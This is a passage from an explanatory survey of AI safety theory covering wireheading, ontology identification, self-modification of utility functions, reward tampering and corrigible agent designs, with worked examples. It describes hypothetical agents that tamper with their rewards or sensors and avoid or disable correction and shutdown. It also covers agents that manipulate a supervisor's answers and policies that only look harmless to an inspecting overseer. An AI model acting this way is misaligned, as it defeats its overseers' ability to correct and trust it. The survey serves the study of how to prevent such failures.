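The condition on $u$ is essential. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function over states that returns whatever the deluded sensor reports. This is a valid function of the world state because the sensor is part of the world. It assigns the highest utility to states in which the sensor always reports 1, so an agent with this function wireheads just like AIXI. Defining utility over the world instead of the percepts therefore does not by itself prevent wireheading. Hibbard's formula allows the same problem, because $u(h,z)$ may depend on the observations in $h$.

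They also consider utility functions that almost meet the condition, where a delusion can change the utility by at most $\epsilon$. A delusion can then change the value of an action by at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the robot might tape over its lens if this made the real floor 0.04 worse, but not if it made the floor 0.1 worse.

One way to get a small $\epsilon$ is to describe the world as a long string of bits and sum the same function over every short stretch of it. Suppose the string has a million bits, each stretch is 100 bits long, and the sensor takes up 50. Tampering with the sensor then affects only about 150 of the nearly one million stretches. This works only if the designer cares about all parts of the world roughly equally and the agent's description is laid out like the world. Everitt and Hutter leave open how plausible these conditions are.

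Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that he considers his model-based utilities different in spirit from utilities based on inner states. They replied that a similar argument seems to apply to both. The two arguments reach somewhat different conclusions. Everitt and Hutter's theorem shows that the agent gains nothing from delusion itself. Hibbard's examples cover a narrower setting but show a stronger result, that the agent loses by deluding itself because it needs accurate observations later.

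### Finding John Smith in the model

Everything so far assumes that the utility function refers to the right part of the model. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, they can define the utility function in terms of the environment's parts from the start. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility is impossible. The physical world falls in between, because designers know a lot about what it contains but not how the agent's model will represent it.

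For this middle case, Hibbard proposes that the designer write a specification, which the agent matches to its model once it has learned one. His example is a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy" and 0 otherwise. The specification could include John's name and address, a description, photographs and recordings of his voice. Hibbard assumes an algorithm will do the matching but does not describe one. He thinks the approach should work because designers can make valid assumptions about the physical world. That may be true, but it leaves most of the difficulty in designing the matching algorithm.

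Matching can fail even when the model is perfect. In Hibbard's first example, the specification "the environment variable that is not observed" picks out $r$ because the agent has learned three separate variables. But an agent could describe the same world with one counter that runs from 1 to 7 and has an extra position for when all three variables are false. This model makes the same predictions but contains no variable $r$, although $r$ is true whenever the counter is at 2, 4, 5 or 6. The matching algorithm would have to discover this rule, which could be very hard in a model with billions of parts. Everitt and Hutter make the same point about neural networks, whose internal states are opaque to their builders.

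If nothing matches, the agent may fail, or it may keep exploring to find a match. If several things match, as with a common name, it needs a rule for choosing between them.

A wrong match is worse, because the agent continues to act as if the match were correct. Its model of a hospital will contain both John Smith's body and his medical record, which lists his name and state of health. If the specification matches the record, the agent can raise its utility by editing it. The agent then has the kind of utility function that Everitt and Hutter warn about, although nobody chose it. Similarly, the photographs in the specification might match an image on a screen.

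Researchers often use diamonds to study this problem because "diamond" is easier to define precisely than "healthy". The LessWrong article *ontology identification* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. An ontology here means the set of things that a model treats as existing. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two difficulties that remain even with such a clear goal. The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since protons are made of quarks, which may be made of something smaller. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to identify which parts of the agent's model represent diamonds.

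Some cases may not have a right answer. In the Alignment Forum comments on *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant asks how there could be any safety guarantee if no true boundary exists between diamonds and everything else. Another replies that a solution need not settle every case, such as that of a diamond that someone takes apart molecule by molecule and puts back together. An agent that maximises expected utility still needs a utility for every outcome it considers. It could avoid ambiguous diamonds by giving them the lowest utility, but it would have to recognise which ones are ambiguous.

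### When the agent's ontology changes

A successful match may not last when the agent's model changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. If it doesn't, the old goal is undefined for the new model's states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

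AIXI avoids this problem because its utility depends on percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same however much its model of the world changes. De Blanc accepts this but finds the approach unsatisfactory, because a reward is only a proxy for what designers care about. A designer who gives up rewards to prevent wireheading therefore has to translate goals between models.

De Blanc's solution covers models with a finite number of hidden states. He looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns to each state of the new model $O_1$ a probability distribution over states of the old model $O_0$. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility under that distribution.

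He looks for a map $\phi$ that lets each model simulate the other. $\phi$ translates a state in the new model into the old model, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, translates the result back. Despite the notation, $\phi^{-1}$ need not be an exact inverse. The translated result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the two models should also agree on what the agent will observe.

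Let the matrix $T^x$ contain a model's probabilities for moving between states after action $x$, and let $A$ contain its probabilities for observations. Write $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ for the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the columns of two matrices, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. With the observation terms written as de Blanc's text describes them, the two maps should minimise

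$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}\big)$$

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

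A simple search program started from random maps and found several different solutions. The best of ten runs matched the positions as follows. The last two columns apply the map to two goals, de Blanc's own and one in which utility rises steadily from left to right:

| New position | Old position | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if the old positions were worth 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
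| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Both results are sensible. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds at the ends of the corridor but less so in the middle, where the new position 3 comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28 and as each of its neighbours with a probability of about 0.36.

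De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. The method also assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. Because the map depends only on the structure of the models, it cannot distinguish two things that play identical roles. If a house contains two identical vases and the designer cares about only one, the map may swap them.

He imagined that in practice the designer would write a utility function for one model, and a procedure would translate it to every other possible model before anyone switched the agent on. The agent could then average over all its models instead of picking one, so it could not gain by steering towards a model under which its utility looked high. But the procedure would need to handle models nobody has thought of yet.

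### Later approaches

As an alternative to looking inside the model, Hibbard suggests in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agent consult the people in it. The agent shows a simulated person a possible future and asks for a score between 0 and 1. Because they communicate in ordinary language, nobody has to know which parts of the model represent that person's opinions.

The scores must come from people as they are now. Suppose a person today would give a tidy house 0.8 and a filthy one 0.2, but brain surgery could make them give the filthy house 1. An agent that used the future person's scores would perform the surgery to get the 1. An agent that uses the present person's scores cleans the house instead, because that raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8. Using present scores removes the motive to alter people, although someone who only looks around a simulated house may still miss the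 dust under the rug.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) starts from the human being's ontology instead of the agent's. It represents this as a function $\lambda$ that takes a whole course of events $\xi$ and returns how strongly each of a finite list of features is present. The person also assigns each feature $\omega$ a number $R(\omega)$ for how much they like it. What they care about is the weighted sum

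$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda(\xi)(\omega)\, R(\omega)$$

For example, if somebody values a clean room at 1 and a broken plate at −2, an afternoon with three clean rooms and one broken plate is worth 1 to them. The function $\lambda$ is an idealisation that the person may not be able to compute. With this definition, we can say more exactly that a match requires the agent to find something in its own model that rises and falls with each feature.

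Designers can extract a world model from an agent that has no explicit one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends a theorem about agents that are good at reaching many different goals. For example, designers can ask a capable robot to choose between two goals for 100 sweeps of a dirty floor: either at most $k$ sweeps clean it, or more than $k$ do. The robot picks the goal that is more likely to succeed. If it changes its choice when $k$ is about 90, it behaves as if each sweep works with a probability of about 0.9. Cifuentes proves that this method still works for agents that choose partly at random, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of repetitions.

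The questions in this method refer to states fixed in advance, including "clean" and "dirty", so the method can show what a robot expects to happen to the floor, but not which part of the robot's machinery represents the floor.

In *OPINE-World* (2026), the agent writes the specification itself. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player knows which actions are available but not what they do. The agent identifies objects on the screen, along with their types, properties and relations, and tracks its uncertainty about them. It then writes one Python program that predicts how the objects will behave and another that calculates reward. Both programs use the agent's own ontology, so nobody has to match a specification written in advance to that ontology. But the reward program is only a hypothesis about the game's goal, which the agent must test through experience.

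## Judging the future by the present utility function or by a later one

Hibbard's agent applies its present model to every future it considers, so it gains nothing by later adopting a model that yields higher utility. An agent that can rewrite its own code may also consider futures in which its utility function is different. It can score such a future by its present utility function or by the later one. The choice matters for every design discussed so far, because an agent might rewrite a reward function, a history utility or a model-based utility.

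### One offer and three agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent types its moves and receives a description of the board and a reward. It then discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

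In their model, each action $a_t = \langle \check a_t, u_{t+1} \rangle$ consists of a move in the world, $\check a_t$, and the utility function for the next step, $u_{t+1}$. An agent that does not modify its utility function chooses $u_{t+1} = u_t$. Each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the weights of all steps add up to 10. Good play earns 0.6 per step. With the new utility function, every move is equally good to the agent, so it plays carelessly, which the original function would score at 0.1 per step. The agent can type the command together with one last good move. The paper defines three agents, which evaluate the offer differently:

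| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that it expects to choose later moves | Value without the command | Value with the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later one | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The later one | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent adds up the utilities it would assign at each later step, which are all 1, so it types the command. The realistic agent predicts the careless play and scores it by its present function, which gives 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5, so it refuses.

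The ignorant agent also uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep playing well, so the command makes no difference to it. If the command brought an extra 0.01, the agent would type it and lose 4.5. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and damage its computer, because it expects to keep choosing good actions afterwards.

### What the proofs establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that installing the constant function 1 is optimal for the hedonistic agent. No utility exceeds 1, so no total exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the constant function reaches that total. After that, the agent's actions in the world no longer matter to it, except perhaps those that keep it alive. They leave open when such an agent would fight for survival and when it would not care about being switched off.

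*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) agrees with Cohen that an agent maximising reward over an unlimited future would protect its control of the reward from people. It adds that even the prospect of tampering with its reward later would give the agent a reason to preserve itself and gain power first.

The idea that agents protect their goals goes back to an informal argument by Stephen Omohundro in 2008. Hibbard proved a version of it for an agent whose policy returns both an action and the policy to use next, $\pi(h) = \langle a', \pi' \rangle$. The value of a policy is

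$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

and the agent's own policy, $\pi^*$, always picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value.

Suppose that after some history $h$, switching to another policy $\pi'$ and taking action $a'$ were strictly better than keeping $\pi^*$ with any action. Then $\pi'$ would also beat $\pi^*$ when both follow action $a'$. The value after $a'$ is an average over the possible observations, so $\pi'$ must beat $\pi^*$ after at least one of them, at some history $h'$. Both values at $h'$ contain the same utility $u(h')$ and the same factor $\gamma$, so the policy-action pair that $\pi'$ picks there must be worth more than the pair that $\pi^*$ picks. This is impossible because $\pi^*$ picks the best pair at every history.

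The proof has three assumptions:

- The discount $\gamma$ is constant. Otherwise the agent might weigh the same future steps differently later, and its present self could gain by binding its later self to a plan.
- The environment can neither read nor change the agent's code. Otherwise it could offer a prize for a change, as in the Simpleton Gambit.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

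The last assumption hides the difference between the realistic and the ignorant agent, because an ignorant agent would also keep its utility function, but only because it breaks ties in favour of doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues drop this rule and prove that every policy a realistic agent adopts will act optimally by the original utility function, however the agent breaks ties. The agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, so a successor that would act worse after even one percept lowers the expected total utility, and the agent rejects it.

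The agent may still make harmless changes, such as adopting a faster program that behaves the same way. It may also adopt one that would act badly in situations that never arise. The designer does not have to forbid self-modification in the utility function, and doing so could also rule out useful improvements.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and that the environment's percepts do not depend on the modifications. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so it does not rule out the chess agent leaving its utility function alone and altering the chessboard program to report wins.

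### Reading a causal influence diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses causal influence diagrams to analyse both kinds of interference. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision, a diamond for a quantity that the agent maximises, and a circle for anything else. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing can directly affect another.

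Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts and maximises clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. The diagram therefore contains two paths:

$$\text{posts} \to \text{clicks}, \qquad \text{posts} \to \text{opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

The designers want the system to use only the direct path. The paper defines a motive to use the path through opinions by considering a hypothetical case in which posts affect clicks directly as before, but the user's opinions are those that some other post would have produced. Suppose the system's best choice is a political post, which the user clicks with probability 0.6. If the user saw this post but held the opinions that an apolitical post would have left, the probability would be 0.5. The 0.1 difference comes from the post's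 effect on opinions. If every optimal policy produces such a difference, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in diagrams with a single decision (which may be the choice of a whole policy), such an incentive is possible exactly when a path runs from the decision through the variable to something that the agent maximises. The designers can remove the path by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. The system still has a reason to recommend posts that the user likes, but gains nothing by changing the user. This works only if the model does not learn the effects of earlier posts, for example because its training data come from posts that users saw individually.

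A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that the incentive may exist, not how strong it is. These conclusions also depend on the designers drawing the arrows correctly. A system with no incentive to change opinions may still change them as a side effect.

### Tampering with the reward function

A cleaning robot can tamper with its reward function, by corrupting the program or the feedback used to train it, or with the function's input, by taping a photo over its camera lens. In ordinary gaming, the robot does something that the program scores highly but the designers never wanted, without tampering with either.

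Let $S_t$ be the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in use at step $t$. An action can then raise the next reward in two ways:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

A standard reinforcement learner maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, so it may use either path. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in his work on the Gödel machine, proposed that the agent at step $k$ should instead maximise

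$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The subscript of $\Theta$ is now fixed at $k$, so the present reward function scores all future states. The agent can no longer raise its score by later installing a function that gives higher rewards. "Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions" calls this current-reward-function optimisation.

The agent must still predict its own later actions. If it expects to choose them by whatever utility function it has at the time, it is realistic, and the paper calls it "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency. If it plans as though it will always follow its present function, it makes essentially the same calculation as the ignorant agent, and the paper calls it "TI-ignoring". An agent whose function changes may act inconsistently over time, for example by carrying rocks to a place and later carrying them away.

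The paper compares the agents on a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks, but the initial reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip each number itself by stepping on a certain square. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and each agent eventually delivers everything it has a reason to deliver:

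| Agent | What it does | Final observed reward per step | Final intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | Sets both numbers to +1, then delivers rocks and diamonds | 3 | −1 |
| Realistic | Avoids the user and the squares, then delivers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignorant | Passes the user without flipping the numbers itself, then delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The realistic agent avoids the user because its diagram contains a longer path. Changing $\Theta_2$ changes the next action, which changes the state that the present function will score:

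$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

In the ignorant agent's plan, $\Theta_2$ does not affect any later action, so there is no such path. The agent neither seeks nor avoids the user, and it receives the correction because the user is on its way.

These results also depend on other arrows being absent from the causal diagram. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent may change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The present reward function must also not reward the agent for having a particular reward function later. For the realistic agent, reward functions must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change its reward function just to learn from the user's reaction.

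### Belief-based rewards

Keeping the reward function fixed does not protect its input. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it last saw in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, which the paper compares to taping pictures to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with them and then visiting the goal area. This leaves the reward function unchanged, so scoring the future by the present function does not discourage it.

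The paper's remedy builds on Hibbard's model-based utility. The reward function depends on the agent's belief state instead of the latest observation. A belief state summarises everything in the history that helps the agent predict later observations. Taping a photo over the lens doesn't increase the robot's reward, because its beliefs, like those of Hibbard's agent, account for the tape.

This requires beliefs that track the real objects. On the grid, the agent can remove the fake diamonds by trying to add a fifth one, after which it sees the real squares again. Tracking the real diamonds therefore helps a model predict these later observations. If no possible observation could reveal where the diamonds were, representing them in the belief state would not improve the model's predictions.

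The problem of change also arises because the reward function must interpret the belief state correctly. A model might represent 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), with "clean" first. After more training, it might put "dirty" first and represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would then return 0.1 instead of 0.9, although the robot's belief about the floor has not changed. A realistic agent may therefore resist further training of its model, or make sure that its reward function changes to match. An ignorant agent has no motive to influence the model, provided that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions and the reward function stays fixed.

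Under all these assumptions, an agent that combines belief-based rewards with the ignorant form of current-reward-function optimisation has no motive for either kind of tampering. Its reward function may still fail to describe what the designers want.

### Resisting correction

The realistic agent's protection of its reward function is a serious drawback when that function is wrong. Suppose 100 steps remain on the grid. The present function gives 2 per step for two rocks in the goal area, but −1 per step for the diamond that a corrected successor would deliver. Even if the detour around the user took 50 steps, it would be worth about 100 by the present function, compared with about −100 for passing the user.

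Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add two related ones. If the agent is supposed to learn its goal through changes to its initial utility function, it has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. And if its designers make it explore more than its own calculations justify, it has a reason to remove the exploration.

The ignorant agent accepts correction because it does not take the effects of correction into account. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show what this means for common learning algorithms. They study settings where the action that is carried out may differ from the one that the agent chose, because a supervisor overrides it or because the agent has damaged itself. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by

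$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum ranges over the actions the agent could choose in the next state $s'$, regardless of what the supervisor then makes it do. Langlois and Everitt prove that the resulting policy is optimal for a world without overrides.

Suppose a robot can take a direct route with a reward of 0.9 or a detour with a reward of 0.8 that disables its off switch. A supervisor stops the robot on the direct route half the time, so that route's average reward is 0.45. With Q-learning, the robot still values the direct route at 0.9 and takes it. The usual version of Sarsa, another standard algorithm, learns from the actions the robot carries out, so the robot learns to take the detour. If Sarsa's updates instead use the action its policy would have chosen, the robot learns to take the direct route. Evolution strategies compare whole policies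 by the reward they collect, so they may favour policies that avoid overrides. If an overseer inspects the policy's inner workings, evolution strategies may even favour a policy that only looks harmless.

If the supervisor is replaced with a patch of gravel that breaks the robot's wheels half the time, the numbers are the same, but the robot should now take the detour around the gravel. A Q-learning robot still drives onto it, because its update rule treats broken wheels and a supervisor's override alike. The ignorant variant therefore does not protect against self-damage or accidental changes to its goal. "Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions" concludes that the choice depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

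Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to avoid this choice by changing the goal itself. The agent first gets the option to refuse any update at no cost. It then receives its whole reward when it selects an action, before anything happens, and plans for no later rewards. With $Q_G$ for an action's value under the original goal, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for refusing and accepting updates, the reward is

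$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot [\,i = 1\,]$$

The agent is thus rewarded as though it had refused the update, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts. With the off switch from the earlier example and a bonus of 0.05, the rewards are:

| Route | Response to a shutdown request | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 0.90 | 0.90 |
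| Direct | Accept | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Disable the switch first | Refuse | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disable the switch first | Accept | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The robot now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. Disabling the switch only wastes time, since a robot that could freely refuse shutdown would not need to disable the switch. The value $Q_G$ can still include the harm from gravel, so the robot has a reason to avoid gravel.

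Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no value on its own persistence, and that the agent performs as well as one with the original goal until an update request arrives. The performance result assumes that outcomes depend on what the agent does, not on which goal it has. If the robot could disable the switch without any loss, the new goal would not discourage it from doing so, so designers must ensure that interference carries at least a small loss. The reward also depends on the agent's prediction of what would happen if it refused updates, and a wrong prediction could still lead the robot to take the detour. A robot that accepts every request sent through the proper channel will also accept a mistaken one.

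## Learning the utility function from reward and other evidence

So far, correcting an agent has meant replacing its utility function. An agent could instead start out uncertain about which utility function is right and treat its percepts as evidence. Dewey proposed this design, the value learner, as an alternative to reward maximisation.

The designer supplies a pool $\mathcal U$ of possible utility functions and a rule $P(u \mid h)$ that gives the probability of each function after the history $h$. The agent then maximises expected utility, averaged over the pool:

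$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{u \in \mathcal U} P(u \mid h_{1:m})\, u(h_{1:m})\Big]\, \xi(e_{1:m} \parallel a_{1:m})$$

The designer no longer has to know the right utility function, only how evidence bears on it. But the agent's percepts now determine which function the agent pursues, and its actions affect its percepts. The agent may therefore try to produce evidence for a function that is easy to satisfy.

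*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a robot that can make paper clips more easily than pencils. It asks its supervisor a leading question that will almost certainly get the answer "paper clips". Suppose the robot has time to make ten paper clips or four pencils, and at first thinks the supervisor is equally likely to want either. A neutral question gets each answer half the time, so it is worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7. If the rule $P$ takes every answer at face value, the leading question is worth about 10.

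Under a better rule, the robot would recognise that the supervisor would have said "paper clips" in any case. The probabilities would stay at one half, so ten paper clips would have an expected utility of only 5, and the robot would ask the neutral question. A value learner's motive to manipulate its evidence therefore depends on its learning rule.

### Rewards as evidence

Everitt and Hutter had earlier studied a value learner whose evidence is an ordinary reward signal, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. The agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$, and receives one reward. A supervisor with the right utility function $u^*$ sees the state and issues the true reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The state includes the condition of the agent's sensors, which may alter the reward before the agent observes it. The agent therefore observes $r = d_s(\check r)$,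 where $d_s$ is the sensors' effect on the reward in state $s$. For example, if the sensor has jammed at 1, $d_s$ always returns 1.

The agent has two separate beliefs:

- $B$ predicts what the agent will see. $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ there.
- $C$ concerns which utility function is right. $C(u)$ is the starting probability of the function $u$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the combined probability of all functions that assign utility $r$ to state $s$.

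The agent takes the observed reward at face value. It discards every function with $u(s) \neq r$ and rescales the probabilities of the others to get $C(u \mid s,r)$. Let $\bar u(s,r)$ be the utility that it then expects state $s$ to have, averaged over the remaining functions. The value of an action is the average of $\bar u$ over the states and rewards that might follow:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\, \bar u(s,r)$$

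Every function that survives the observation has $u(s) = r$, so $\bar u(s,r)$ is just $r$:

$$\bar u(s,r) = \sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s,r) = r \sum_u C(u \mid s,r) = r$$

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r r\, B(r \mid s)$$

This is the expected observed reward. Without a further constraint, the agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser and has the same motive to wirehead. (The proof assumes that the pool contains at least one function to fit each reward the agent might see.)

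### A condition that forbids rigging

Suppose a robot's owner wants either a clean floor or tidy shelves, and the robot gives each possibility a probability of ½. It has time only to sweep the floor. With a working sensor, it expects a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it values sweeping at 0.5. If it also jams the sensor at 1, it is certain to see a 1 and will then conclude that the owner wanted a clean floor, so it values this plan at 1.

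The two beliefs disagree about the jammed sensor. $B$ gives the reward 1 a probability of 1, while $C$ gives only a probability of ½ that a swept floor deserves it. Everitt and Hutter use this disagreement to detect rigging. They allow an action only if, in every state $s$ that it might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for all } r$$

| State after sweeping | $B(1 \mid s)$ | $C(1 \mid s)$ | Value without the condition | Allowed |
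|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor works | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Sensor jammed at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

The no-wireheading theorem follows from Bayes' rule. For any allowed action, one can replace $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$, which cancels:

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s,r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\, \frac{C(u)\, C(r \mid s,u)}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u)$$

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\, u(s)$$

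Here $C(r \mid s,u)$ is 1 if $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise, so it sums to 1 over all rewards and the observed reward drops out of the value. The value now depends only on the state of the world and the starting probabilities of the utility functions, so the agent can't gain by influencing what it concludes about the utility function.

The condition still lets the agent learn. Deciding to look in a fridge should not change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

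In the paper's example, a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a function under which a loss is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Without the condition, the agent loses on purpose and fakes a reward of 1, which rules out the correct function, so the agent values this plan at 1. With the condition, losing without faking the reward is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

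If an agent maximised the final formula directly over several steps, its goal would change with each reward, so it would have the same reason as the realistic agent to avoid learning. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead values future states using the probabilities it will have after seeing the reward.

### Experiments and limits

Everitt and Hutter tested the condition in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor behaviours: working, reversing the sign of the reward, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. A reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent considered ten possible utility functions and took only actions that the condition allowed. Under most settings, all the allowed actions led to states with a working sensor.

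The paper compares four types of agent:

| Agent | Easy to control | Avoids wireheading | What the designer must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Yes | No | Nothing further |
| Agent with a fixed utility over states | No | Yes | The utility function |
| Value learner in general | Depends | Depends | How observations bear on each utility function |
| Value reinforcement learner with the condition | Yes | Yes | The starting probabilities $C(u)$ |

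The last row depends on several assumptions. The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It rules out an incentive to wirehead, but the agent could still damage its sensor by accident, or someone else could damage it. Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with them.

The condition also allows some faults. If the robot's sensor swaps 0 and 1, both rewards still have a probability of ½, so the swap satisfies the condition. The robot would then learn the opposite of what its owner wants. It has no incentive to make the swap, but the condition gives it no reason to avoid the swap either. Everitt and Hutter expect their agent to prefer undamaged signals because altering a signal can never make it more informative. But this swap leaves the signal equally informative, so their argument doesn't rule it out.

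They also lack a robust way to supply $C$. They suggest calculating it from the rewards the agent expects in a few states where the designers know the sensor works. For example, if the robot expects a 1 with probability ½ after sweeping the floor and leaving the shelves untidy, then $C$ must give the clean-floor function a probability of ½. A room with a clean floor and tidy shelves would not help, because both functions give it a 1. In the toy model, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of all ten functions. It is unclear how well this works if the pool is infinite or no choice of $C$ matches $B$ exactly.

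The designer could instead start from $C$ and construct $B$, but would then have to specify how each possible state of the sensors alters the reward. A designer who could do that could simply tell the agent to maximise the expected true reward.

Besides rewards, the agent could learn about the utility function from what the supervisor does or recommends, but it could manipulate that evidence too. Everitt and Hutter expect a similar condition to help there.

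### Motivated value selection

An agent can also steer its conclusions by refusing to collect evidence. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a deliberately absurd example. An agent is unsure whether the right utility function counts cakes baked or people killed, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmer which function is right.

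If the agent doesn't ask, it kills three people, because this has an expected utility of 1.5 and a cake has only 0.5. The value of asking depends on what it expects to hear and which probabilities it uses to judge the result:

| Expected answer | Probabilities used to judge the result | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, equally likely | Those after the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
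| Either, equally likely | The present ones | 1 | 1.5 |
| Certainly "cake" | Those after the answer | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent bakes one cake or kills three people, depending on the answer, and either result counts in full, so it asks. In the second row, it discounts both results by half and prefers not to ask.

In the third row, the more serious case, the agent uses its later probabilities, as a value learner should, but it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". It avoids asking because its rule changes the probabilities only when it hears the answer. If it could bake three cakes or kill one person, asking would be worth 3 instead, and it would give up almost 1.5 units of utility to hear the word "cake".

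Armstrong's first remedy is to require that no action can change the expected probability of any utility function:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u) \text{ after action } a\big] = P(u)$$

Stuart Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics requires an agent's current values to equal the average of the values it might hold after learning more, weighted by their probabilities. A Bayesian's beliefs about facts always obey the corresponding rule. Under this principle, an agent that is certain to be told to value only cake must already value only cake, so it would gain nothing by not asking. Everitt and Hutter's consistency condition enforces a version of this principle.

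Armstrong shows with a variation that the requirement is not sufficient. The agent can make either cake or death, three of whichever is easier or one of whichever is harder. It does not yet know which is easier, but will find out before it acts. Without advice, it will choose the easy option, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it expects the programmer to say that the hard option is the right one, asking is worth only 1. The agent therefore prefers not to ask, even though cake and death are equally likely to be hard and both utility functions keep an expected probability of ½ whether or not it asks.

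Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact, including which option is easy. This condition removes the motive, but he does not know how to design an agent that meets it and suspects that it may be too strong.

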